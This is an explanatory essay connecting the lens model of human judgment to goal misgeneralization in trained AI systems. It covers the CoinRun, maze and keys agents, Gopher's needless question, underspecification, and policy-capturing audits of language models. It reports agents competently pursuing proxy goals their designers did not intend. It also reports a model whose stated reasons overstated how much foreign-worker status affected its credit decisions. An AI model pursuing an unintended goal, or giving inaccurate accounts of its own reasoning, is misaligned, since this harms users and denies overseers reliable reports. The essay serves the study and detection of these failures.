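# When learned systems trust a cue that has stopped tracking its target: the lens model and goal misgeneralization

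## The lens model and goal misgeneralization

The lens model, a framework from the psychology of judgment, describes how people use partly reliable cues to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather or a stranger's intelligence. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked first in Vienna and later at Berkeley, gave the model its lasting form in the 1950s. Goal misgeneralization is a much newer term from artificial intelligence research. It refers to a failure in which a trained system keeps its skills under new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The two literatures developed mostly separately, but both concern learners that can do well for a long time by following a cue that merely correlates with what matters, and can keep following it after the correlation breaks down.

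### Judging from imperfect cues

Someone looks out of the window at seven in the morning and decides whether it will rain before evening. Any rain is still hours away, so the person has to rely on a grey sky, a damp wind, a falling barometer and perhaps an aching knee. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) also uses weather forecasting to introduce the model.

The rain is the target, the state of the world that the judgment has to track. The sky, the wind, the barometer and the knee are cues, observable features that carry (or seem to carry) some information about the target. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with the target in a given environment. Cue utilization is the correlation, or regression weight, that links a cue to the judge's forecasts. Achievement is the correlation between the forecasts and the actual rain over many days. Cue redundancy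 is the correlation among the cues themselves, since grey skies and falling barometers, for example, tend to occur together.

A cue's validity depends on the environment. A west wind may bring rain on one coast and dry air on another, in which case the correlation from the first coast is worthless on the second. Utilization need not follow validity, so the owner of the knee may trust it completely whatever its validity. Because utilization is only a correlation, it does not establish that a cue influenced the judge's forecast. Testing that requires changing the cue, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the forecast changes. The size of the change is the judge's reliance on the cue.

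Measured validities are often modest. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, reported early results from a doctoral student, Stanford Seidner, who measured how well features of magazine photographs indicate the real distance of the objects in them. An object's height in the picture correlated about .6 with its distance, the number of things between two objects about .4 with the difference in their depth, and brightness about .2 with distance. The sample was small, with 75 instances from 12 pictures for each cue. Cues to a person's character or ability were weaker. Height, for example, correlated with IQ at about .10 or .15. Brunswik thought that utilization could be lower or higher than validity, and suspected that it was higher in many social stereotypes. He argued that in a well-adjusted organism the two should at least have the same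 rank order, with the most valid cue carrying the most weight.

### From a drawing to an equation

The image of the lens came from Fritz Heider, Brunswik's colleague around 1930, and Kaufmann and colleagues consider it somewhat misleading to credit Brunswik alone. Light scatters from a source, passes through a convex lens and converges on a second point. Similarly, an object produces many cues, and an observer combines them into one judgment.

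In 1935 Brunswik and Edward Tolman, a Berkeley psychologist known for his work on learning in rats, published "The Organism and the Causal Texture of the Environment". They described a world in which objects and events are causally connected, but only loosely, so an animal must use nearby things as signs of distant ones. They sorted cues by how much an animal could depend on them. A reliable cue nearly always occurs with its object, an ambiguous cue occurs about as often with other things, and a misleading cue occurs more often with something else.

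Brunswik later replaced these kinds with a number. *Brunswik's original lens model* (Wolf, 2005) quotes his explanation that validity combines "confirming and disconfirming (misleading) instances" in one statistic. A cue with a validity of .8 therefore still misleads sometimes, and that figure describes only the environment the instances came from. Brunswik held that organisms cope with weak cues by using several that can substitute for one another, which he called vicarious functioning. In a 1939 experiment, he tested rats on imperfect cues by rewarding them on both sides of a simple maze, but more often on one side. He estimated that they began to notice the difference somewhere between a 67–33 split and a 75–25 split.

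Kenneth Hammond extended the lens model from perception to professional judgment in 1955. He asked ten clinical psychologists to estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, then compared the estimates with scores on a standard intelligence test. Median achievement was .47. Hammond's study treated both the clinicians and the environment as sets of correlations but left open how to combine them. *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* (Hogarth and Karelaia, 2006) traces the answer to two papers from 1964, one by Hursch, Hammond and Hursch and the other a three-page note by Ledyard Tucker, whose formulation became the usual one.

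### The lens model equation

The equation rests on two linear regressions over the same list of cues. One predicts the target from the cues; the other predicts the judge's responses from them. Achievement, r_a, then splits as follows:

r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

R_e is the correlation between the target and its best linear prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the environment is, and a judge cannot raise it by weighting the listed cues more skillfully. R_s is the same quantity for the judge's responses, and measures how well the cues predict them. A forecaster who gives different answers to the same sky on different mornings has a low R_s. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It measures how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the environment's. C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals,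 the parts of the target and the responses that the regressions fail to predict. A positive C means that the responses match the target in some way that the regressions miss, either because the judge uses a cue that the investigator omitted or because the target and the responses both depend on the cues nonlinearly.

The equation follows from the fact that least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with any weighted sum of the cues, including the prediction on the other side of the lens. Two of the four possible covariances between the sides are therefore zero, leaving the covariance between the two predictions and the covariance between the two residuals. If the target and responses each have a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have standard deviations R_e and R_s, and the residuals have standard deviations √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²). Each covariance is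 the product of its two standard deviations and their correlation, which is G for the predictions and C for the residuals. Adding the two covariances gives the equation. Because it is an identity, no experiment could refute it, but it is useful for diagnosis.

Suppose that R_e is .8, R_s is .9 and C is zero. A judge with perfect matching (G = 1) achieves .72. If G drops to .5, achievement falls to .36. A perfectly matched judge would also achieve .36 if R_e were only .4, so we can't tell from achievement alone whether a judge has the wrong weights or a hard task. G can also be negative, in which case a judge with C at zero does worse than someone who guesses.

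G compares predictions rather than cue weights, so when cues are highly redundant, a judge can put the weight on the wrong cue and still have a G close to 1.

### How well people match their environments

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics from 78 works that appeared between 1954 and 2006, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The 2008 version, published under the same title in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 249 environments from 86 papers. Both versions broadly conclude that achievement is on average fairly high and that people perform about as well, cognitively, in noisy environments as in predictable ones. The averages below come from the 2007 version.

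Mean achievement was .55. Environmental predictability averaged .79, response consistency .80 and matching .81, while C averaged only .05. The median for matching was higher, .91, so in most of these tasks people weighted the cues almost as a regression would have, and a minority of badly matched tasks pulled the mean down. With perfect matching, and with predictability and consistency at their averages, achievement would be about .63, so noise in the world and inconsistency in the judge lowered achievement more than wrong weights did. This estimate is rough because multiplying the averages doesn't give the average of the products. Applying a regression model of the judges consistently would have raised achievement from .55 to .64.

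Matching (G) still had the strongest correlation with achievement, at .77 across environments. G averaged .71 in tasks with more than three cues and .88 in tasks with fewer. C was .03 when the experimenter supplied the cues and .13 when judges had to find or infer them. Karelaia and Hogarth interpreted this difference as a sign that the judges were using information the investigators had not listed.

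How far these averages generalize is uncertain. Psychologists chose the environments, and Karelaia and Hogarth call it patently false to treat them as random draws from a wider population. Many of the papers also gave no value for C, which the meta-analysis set to zero. More importantly here, a high G describes a judge only in the environment where it was measured, and doesn't show which cues the judge would follow if their validities changed.

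### A trained system with the wrong goal

That question returned in research on reinforcement learning, which trains a program, the agent, by trial and error: a reward function gives a number to what the agent does, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that meets changed conditions after training, a distribution shift. Goal misgeneralization occurs, on their definition, if the agent now earns low reward because it goes on acting capably while appearing to optimize a different reward. They call the reward used in training the intended objective and the one the agent appears to optimize the behavioral objective. (Their best-known agent had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and ran there when the coin lay elsewhere.)

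Langosco and colleagues test whether an agent is "acting capably" by comparing two explanations of its path. One treats the path as the work of a policy directed at some goal, whatever that goal is. The other treats it as the output of a device, meaning a policy that has not been optimized toward any goal. If reward is low and the goal-directed explanation gives the observed paths the higher probability on average, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues add two necessary conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not afterwards. These conditions are not sufficient, since a learner may still settle on the right objective.

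*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offered a broader definition that does not require reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there must fit some other goal and not the intended one. It counts as capable if a little tuning would bring the capability out. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal or want anything. In one example, the language model Gopher was prompted with ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown variables whose values had to be requested. When then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher produced the question "What's 6?" before answering.

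Another case from Shah and colleagues shows how goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence and from specification gaming. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that it does not know at the start. During training a partner always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it showed goal misgeneralization. It steered skilfully past the obstacles, followed the partner and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe its past reward. This did more damage than incompetence would have, because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties. The reward was not at fault, since training had rewarded only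 the correct order. If the designers had rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, the behaviour might have looked the same, but it would have been specification gaming, in which a system exploits a flawed reward.

The lens model's terms fit this case fairly well. The partner's path was a cue with near-perfect validity in training, and it became the proxy, something that varied with the target but was not the target. The wrong-order partner supplied a distinguishing case, one in which proxy and target call for different responses. In the equation's terms, misgeneralization resembles a fall in G while R_s stays high, since the agent responds to its cues as consistently as before but the weights it gives them no longer suit the environment. Loss of competence looks more like a fall in R_s. The analogy is loose, though, because an agent acts over many steps and changes what it will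 see next, whereas a weather forecaster's predictions don't affect the weather.

The lens model equation can be applied directly to language models. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked several models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, then regressed both the truth and the answers on properties of the text. In four models that had been further trained to act as assistants, G lay between −.49 and −.61. These models treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI authorship, but in these messages they were signs of human authorship. The table follows Laubrock's list of corresponding terms in the two fields, except for the last two rows, which draw on the two definitions of goal misgeneralization.

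| Term | Psychology of judgment | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Target | distal criterion | ground truth, label |
| Cue | proximal cue | input feature |
| Cue validity | ecological validity | correlation between feature and label |
| Cue utilization | cue utilization | feature importance, feature attribution |
| Achievement | achievement, functional validity | accuracy |
| Matching index (G) | matching | agreement of decision rules |
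| Policy capturing | judgment analysis | behavioural surrogate model |
| Proxy | cue that is valid in one environment only | behavioral objective, misgeneralized goal |
| Distribution shift | change of environment | distribution shift |

The two fields use some similar terms differently. "Criterion" means the target in Brunswik's lens model but often means a loss function in machine learning code, and "validation" in machine learning is unrelated to the validity of a cue.

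Researchers disagree about how to detect a system's reliance on a proxy. Some hold that testers must build cases that separate the cues and see which one the behaviour follows. A second view, based on Brunswik's rule of representative design, is that test cases support conclusions only about the conditions they were sampled from. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks hold that one must examine what a system represents and which of those representations affect its output. Others argue that a goal is more than a set of cue weights, so even a complete account of the weights could miss what an agent is pursuing.

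These views differ on which cue a learner comes to rely on when two cues go together in training, whether that reliance fades once the cue loses its validity, and whether anyone can find an unsuspected cue before it fails.

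## Why good performance in training hides which cue is used

An agent that follows a proxy can score as well in training as one that pursues the target, so designers who look only at the score cannot tell which they have built. The standard demonstration, the agent that ran past a coin, comes from one of four experiments in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent until it did well, then changed one feature of its surroundings.

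### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade-style video games. A program generates the levels, which vary too much for an agent to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves. The agents saw only the screen's pixels and learned by proximal policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning in which one part of the network, the actor, chooses the moves and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Training normally ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. The results were consistent across ten runs with different random seeds. Apart from one experiment with mixed levels, no agent saw the altered levels during training.

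In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the level ended when the agent touched it. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

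An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw success rate is hard to interpret. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, retrained the standard agent and found that it got the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, which could pass for partial success. But a script that only ever moved right, with some jumping, got the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the agent's skill at avoiding hazards could explain the difference, and they recorded it jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin sat in view behind it. (Two of them work for Aligned AI, a company whose own training method the paper promotes, but the comparison with the script doesn't depend on that method.)

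Shah and colleagues checked this more directly. They reproduced the result with a different learning algorithm, then made the coin invisible, and the agent's average reward stayed nearly the same. Since nothing else changed, the agent must have relied very little on seeing the coin. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained may have relied on it slightly, because it missed the coin somewhat less often than they calculated a policy that couldn't see the coin would.

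Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which between 0 and 20% had randomly placed coins. They counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those in the original training, and separately how often agents reached the end without the coin on levels where it had been moved. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents ran past far fewer coins at test, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level, after which agents could collect coins placed anywhere. The original 100,000 levels had varied in many ways, but the coin was at the right-hand end in all of them.

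The actor and the critic had learned different proxies. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it. In the training levels the wall was solid and the coin lay beside it, so moving right also meant reaching the wall and collecting the coin.

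In a maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully randomized mazes. Somewhat to the researchers' surprise, agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was already an imperfect guide. A little variety in training was therefore enough to correct the coin agent but not the mouse. One possible reason is that an agent that goes to the corner first is hardly penalized when the cheese is only a few squares away. That can't be the whole explanation, since CoinRun agents learned well from coins that were all near the end of the level.

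A variant of the maze removed location as a cue. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. At test, the agent had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on what the designers wanted, because the training reward fit "yellow things" and "lines" equally well.

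In Keys and Chests, the proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the target, opening chests. The agent moves through a maze and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned this proxy partly because it encountered keys more often than rewards.

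Descriptions such as "go right" are hypotheses about behaviour, supported by follow-up tests such as the permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal criterion that compares a goal-directed explanation of a path with an undirected one, but they calculated it only for scripted paths in a small grid. The probability that a path was goal-directed was .9999 for a path to the goal's old position and .067 for one that wandered at random unless it happened on a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

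### Shields and questions

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent when they changed only the length of its episodes. The agent moved around a 14-by-14 grid that began with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple earned one point. Colliding with a monster lost the agent one point unless it held a shield, in which case both the monster and the shield disappeared. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time. The researchers then tested the agent on 200-step episodes. By the later steps it had often destroyed every monster, so shields were useless, but it kept collecting them and took fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200.

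The short episodes contained the information needed to separate the two goals, since apples earned points and shields never did. But an agent that always preferred shields scored well while monsters were around, so training did little to weaken that preference. The agent's behaviour fell somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters.

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter language model that generated the question "What's 6?", only a prompt and no further training. Each of the prompt's ten worked examples contained two unknowns, so "ask for every unknown value" and "ask at least one question, then answer" fit them equally well. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, and generated a needless question only when there were none. The prompt also included an instruction to give the value of the expression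 once all the variables were known. This should have ruled out a question about 6 + 2, but the examples had more influence than the instruction.

### Two cues and one score

Shah and colleagues describe such cases using two settings of a system's parameters that both score well in training but behave differently afterwards. A short calculation with two cues shows how close the training scores can be.

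Let the intended cue, the proxy and the target each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The cues have validities v₁ and v₂, and their correlation with each other is ρ. A judge responds with the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the intended cue and x₂ is the proxy. The covariance between this sum and the target is w₁v₁ + w₂v₂, and the variance of the sum is w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives the judge's achievement:

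r_a = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ρ)

Suppose v₁ is .90, v₂ is .88 and ρ is .98. Conditions then shift so that the proxy has no validity and no correlation with the intended cue. Three judges with fixed weights perform as follows.

| Judge | Achievement in training | G in training | Achievement after the shift | G after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended cue only | .90 | 1.00 | .90 | 1.00 |
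| Equal weights | .89 | .99 | .64 | .71 |
| Proxy only | .88 | .98 | 0 | 0 |

In training, the three judges are within .02 of one another, and even the judge who uses only the proxy has a matching index of .98. After the shift, that judge's responses do not correlate with the target. All three judges respond to their cues with perfect consistency throughout (R_s stays at 1), so the collapse is due entirely to a loss of matching.

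One proxy with these properties copies the intended cue in 98% of cases and takes an unrelated value in the other 2%, so ρ is .98 and v₂ is .98 × .90, or about .88. In this much simpler setting, the share of distinguishing cases that changed the CoinRun agent would lower a pure proxy user's score by only .02. A learning algorithm can exploit a difference that small because it keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever scores slightly higher. But a person can't tell from a score of .88 that a judge used the proxy, because a judge who relies only on the intended cue but is a little inconsistent, with an R_s of .98 and a C of zero, would also score .88.

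A judge's responses, like the score, can fail to show which cue the judge uses. A judge who uses only the intended cue gives responses that correlate .98 with the proxy. An investigator who measures cue utilization by simple correlation would conclude that this judge uses the proxy heavily, even though changing the proxy alone would not change any response.

Regression can in principle separate the two cues, but their redundancy makes the estimates unstable by multiplying the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 25 here. Suppose the judge who uses only the intended cue has an R_s of .9, and an investigator collects 100 responses. The true weight on the proxy is zero, but the 95% confidence interval around the estimate would extend about .44 in each direction, compared with about .09 if the cues were uncorrelated. Matching that precision with the redundant cues would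 require roughly 25 times as many responses. Regression can recover the weights exactly when responses are a noiseless linear function of a short list of cues, but this is true of few people or neural networks.

When ρ reaches 1, more data of the same kind doesn't help at all. The two cues take the same value in every training case, so the response depends only on the sum w₁ + w₂, and every way of dividing that sum between the cues gets the same score. The original CoinRun levels were like this because reaching the end and getting the coin always went together. Testing on held-out levels from the same generator would not have exposed the proxy either.

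Shah and colleagues give a small example with three cues, in which an assistant learns from Alice's past bookings how she chooses flights. Alice prefers cheap flights (a weight of −1 on cost), dislikes flying at night (−3) and strongly dislikes stops (−5). In both training bookings, she took the only non-stop flight on offer. An assistant with weights of 1 on cost, 2 on night flights and −5 on stops would have made the same two choices, although it treats expensive night flights as desirable. Given a new list of flights, it books the one Alice would like least.

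### The flat maximum

Psychologists studied the same arithmetic in the 1970s, when they asked how good a set of weights has to be. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, recounts a 1974 finding by Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan. People made worse predictions than regression models, which was no great surprise by then, but they also did worse than linear models with random weights. Models with equal weights did better still on new samples. Dawes made the same case in a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, with the condition that each random weight must have the right sign. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, he called models with such weights "improper".

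Wainer argued that the explanation lay in regression itself and not in any special human ineptitude. With one standardized cue, using a weight a instead of the best weight β loses (β − a)² of the target's variance. If the best weight is .9, any weight from .8 to 1 costs at most 1% of the variance. With several uncorrelated cues the losses simply add up. Suppose the best weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75 and a forecaster uses .5 for all of them. The expected loss is then 1/48 of the variance per cue, or about 2%. (Wainer's theorem has 1/96, which is too small by a factor of two, but the loss is modest either way.)

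One kind of weighting error reduces accuracy even less when cues are correlated. By Wainer's general formula, moving an amount of weight d from one cue to another, starting from the best weights, reduces the explained share of the variance by 2d²(1 − ρ). At a ρ of .98, moving .9 from the intended cue to the proxy loses about 3% of the variance, a fiftieth of the loss if the cues were uncorrelated. Accuracy plotted against the weights has a broad, level top, which the decision analysts Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards studied under the name "flat maximum".

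*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) presents the failure of conventional statistics to tell competing models apart as an advantage for forecasters, because it lets them choose whichever model is cheapest to build and easiest to use. But the same failure makes it hard to find out which cue a judge relies on. It also makes the high average matching in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis less impressive, at least for tasks with redundant cues.

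The robustness that Wainer claimed for equal weights is limited. Equal weights protect against chance patterns and outliers in the sample used for fitting, and Wainer's new samples came from the same population as the old ones. Equal weights only partly protect against a cue that loses its validity, as the drop from .89 to .64 illustrates.

### Underspecification

Machine learning researchers encountered the problem in models that did well in the laboratory but badly in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If those predictors work in different ways, some may fail under new conditions while others don't, and selecting by held-out performance alone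 can't distinguish them.

They distinguish this from the more familiar case in which using the proxy really does improve performance in training. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so the best possible predictor for those photographs would have had to use the marks. In the two-cue example above, by contrast, the best weights are about .95 on the intended cue and −.05 on the proxy, so a judge can ignore the proxy and lose almost no accuracy. The problem is that a judge who relies on the proxy alone is nearly as accurate.

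D'Amour and colleagues begin with an epidemic model that has the same structure as perfectly correlated cues. The model has one parameter for how fast a disease spreads and another for how long people stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, the growth rate of infections depends only on a particular combination of the two, so many pairs of values fit the early data equally well. Some of those pairs give predicted peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure returns one pair or another depending on an arbitrary starting value.

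D'Amour and colleagues' genetic example uses real data with nearly collinear cues. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that researchers usually sort them into clusters and keep one variant from each as its representative. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of a mostly British group in the UK Biobank to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, picking different representatives each time. The predictors performed about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only .135, so choosing the predictor that did best on the British participants would have been a poor way to find one that did well on the other group.

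Neural networks that differ only in the random seed used in training can score almost the same on ordinary tests but behave differently in other conditions. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also trained five copies of BERT, a language model then in wide use, and adapted each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models' ratings all had correlations with human ratings between .87 and .90, but the models varied considerably in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The researchers measured this by checking whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor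 is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or to one about a woman. The associations closely followed US employment statistics in one model and much less closely in another.

Retraining with different random seeds can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out, and D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a conservative test. The CoinRun training levels, for example, left open whether the agent would learn to pursue the coin or the right-hand end. The agents from all ten runs headed right, so an investigator looking for disagreement between them would have been reassured to find none. The learning procedure had settled the choice the same way every time, for reasons related to which cues are easier to learn.

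The 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization extended the idea from prediction to the pursuit of goals. Langosco and colleagues write that in CoinRun and the mazes, the link between what the agent observes and what earns reward is underspecified. They conclude that misgeneralization is unavoidable there unless the learner's built-in preferences happen to match the designers' intentions. Shah and colleagues likewise trace goal misgeneralization to feedback that is correct but fits more than one goal. Others have responded with methods that train several predictors and push them to rely on different features, so that researchers can find cases where the predictors disagree.

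### A preference that appeared only in transfer

People can also finish training with preferences that their training choices don't reveal. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) includes a summary of a 1971 experiment by the psychologists Robbins and Medin. Twenty-six college-age subjects repeatedly chose between the two letters in each of three pairs. Both letters in a pair were equally likely to be correct, but that probability differed between pairs. Subjects learned only whether the letter they had chosen was correct. They showed no preference during training. Robbins and Medin then presented the letters in all combinations, including letters from different pairs, without feedback. Subjects now preferred the letter that had been more likely to be correct.

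The preference was sensible, so the subjects were not trusting a bad proxy. The experiment resembles the AI cases in the design of its training trials, which never set a better letter against a worse one, so the subjects had no chance to show what they had learned. Withholding feedback in the transfer tests also mattered, because subjects who were told the right answers might have learned the preference during those tests.

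## The view that behaviour must be tested where the cues disagree

Robbins and Medin found their subjects' preferences by offering them pairs of letters that had never appeared together in training. Behavioural testers would test any learner this way. They find or build cases in which the cues call for different responses, and see which cue the learner follows.

The argument for this approach follows from the definition of reliance as the effect of changing one cue while the rest stay fixed. Making that change and watching the response reveals reliance directly, whereas scores, correlations and the judge's own explanations give only indirect evidence. The test requires no access to the inside of a system, so it works for a stockbroker as well as for a language model available only over the internet. It also examines behaviour, which is what causes harm. A network may represent a proxy in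 great detail, but the proxy can't cause a failure if it never affects the output.

Shah and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they made the coin in CoinRun invisible. Psychologists who study judgment first used a different method, estimating how much weight a judge gives each cue from ordinary judgments. That method's weaknesses explain much of the appeal of changing cues on purpose.

### Capturing a judge's policy

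The method is called policy capturing. The investigator lists the cues that the judge might be using and codes every case on each of them. The judge then responds to the cases, of which there must be many more than there are cues. Next, the investigator fits the lens model's regression for the responses:

Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

Y is the judge's response, the Xs are the cues, the bs are the captured weights, and e is the part of the response that the weights don't explain. If the investigator knows the target's true values, the lens model's regression of the target on the cues gives the weights that the environment would justify. Comparing the captured weights with these, or more simply with the cue validities, shows which cues the judge weights too heavily or too lightly.

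Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, applied a version of this to two young stockbrokers. He asked one of them, Broker A, for the fewest facts he would be comfortable basing a recommendation on. Broker A picked 11 from Standard & Poor's reports, including dividend yield, price-to-earnings ratio and the trend in quarterly earnings. Facts like these tend to be correlated in real companies, so Slovic invented companies instead. He limited each fact to two values, such as high or low, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible combinations. From these he used a balanced sixteenth, 128 companies in which the 11 cues were uncorrelated. Each broker spent nine or ten hours over three weeks rating how strongly he would recommend buying or avoiding each stock.

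Only six of the 11 facts had a significant effect of their own on Broker A's ratings, although he had chosen all 11 and given an elaborate rationale for each. Slovic thought that using all 11 at once might have been too difficult. Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone who chose stocks in much the same way, but their ratings correlated at only .32. Afterwards, each broker divided 100 points among the facts by how much he thought each had influenced him. Broker A's points were extremely close to one measure of the captured weights, and Broker B's were less accurate. Both men's points differed from a second measure, based on shares of variance. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer the first measure, so the close match is weak evidence that Broker A knew his own weights.

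The brokers also interpreted some facts in light of others. Broker A preferred a high dividend yield when profit margins were falling and a low one when they were rising. A regression with one weight per cue would average these opposite effects and might make him appear to hardly care about yield. Slovic could detect such combinations because his design included them in balanced numbers. But his invented companies had no future share prices, so he couldn't calculate cue validities or tell whether either broker was good at the job.

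Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used policy capturing on language models and real cases. They wanted to know whether a model that makes decisions for an organization would weigh the evidence as the organization does. In their first study, the organization was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of its decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation, and had a language model code each case on 45 yes-or-no cues about matters such as delay and access to counsel. Ten language models then decided the cases. Weller and Barkett regressed the court's decisions and each model's decisions on the same cues, and compared the two lists of weights by their cosine:

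cos θ = (b_org · b_model) / (‖b_org‖ ‖b_model‖)

The cosine is 1 if the weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. It ranged from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to .84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and correlated at .85 with the share of the court's decisions that a model reproduced. When Weller and Barkett put the court's captured weights into the prompt by describing cues as strong, moderate or weak indicators, the cosine rose by .91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by .68 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

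In the second study, which used historical German data on consumer credit, the models reproduced the lender's policy badly. On 600 cases, half of them good risks, five models agreed with the recorded rating 44% to 54% of the time, while a regression on the same cues agreed 71.5% of the time. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good, yet their accuracy differed by only about four percentage points.

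The lender's past decisions gave noticeable weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett described the lender's policy in the prompt, the models gave more weight to the state of an applicant's checking account and the length and size of the loan. Their weight on sex and marital status stayed about the same, and four of the five gave less weight to foreign-worker status. Claude Haiku 4.5 nevertheless labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the small weights that the regressions found. An auditor who read only the model's stated reasons would have overestimated how much foreign-worker status affected its decisions.

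Captured weights can be misleading too. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that their regressions can't detect cues missing from the list or combinations of cues. Correlated cues are a further problem, because Weller and Barkett used ridge regression, which shrinks weights towards zero to keep them stable and so tends to spread weight across correlated cues. In the earlier two-cue example, the cues had a correlation of .98. One judge used only the intended cue and the other used only the proxy, so the cosine between their true weights is 0. In the linear version, with a penalty equal to a tenth of each cue's variance, the first judge would appear to give the intended cue a weight of .56 and the proxy .39, however many cases the investigator collected. The second judge would appear to do the reverse. The cosine between the estimated weights would then be .94, so judges who share no cue would look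 nearly identical. How much this affects the court and credit results depends on how strongly their cues were correlated.

### What a matched edit adds

A matched edit avoids this difficulty. The tester takes a case, copies it with one cue changed, collects a response to each version and averages the difference in responses over many pairs. The correlation between cues in the environment no longer matters, because only one cue varies within a pair.

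The gain in precision can be large. In the earlier example, 100 ordinary responses from a judge who ignored the proxy left the estimate of the proxy's weight uncertain by about .44 in either direction. If the tester instead collects 100 responses as 50 pairs, and moves the proxy from one standard deviation below its mean to one above within each pair, the uncertainty falls to about .09, the same as if the cues had been uncorrelated.

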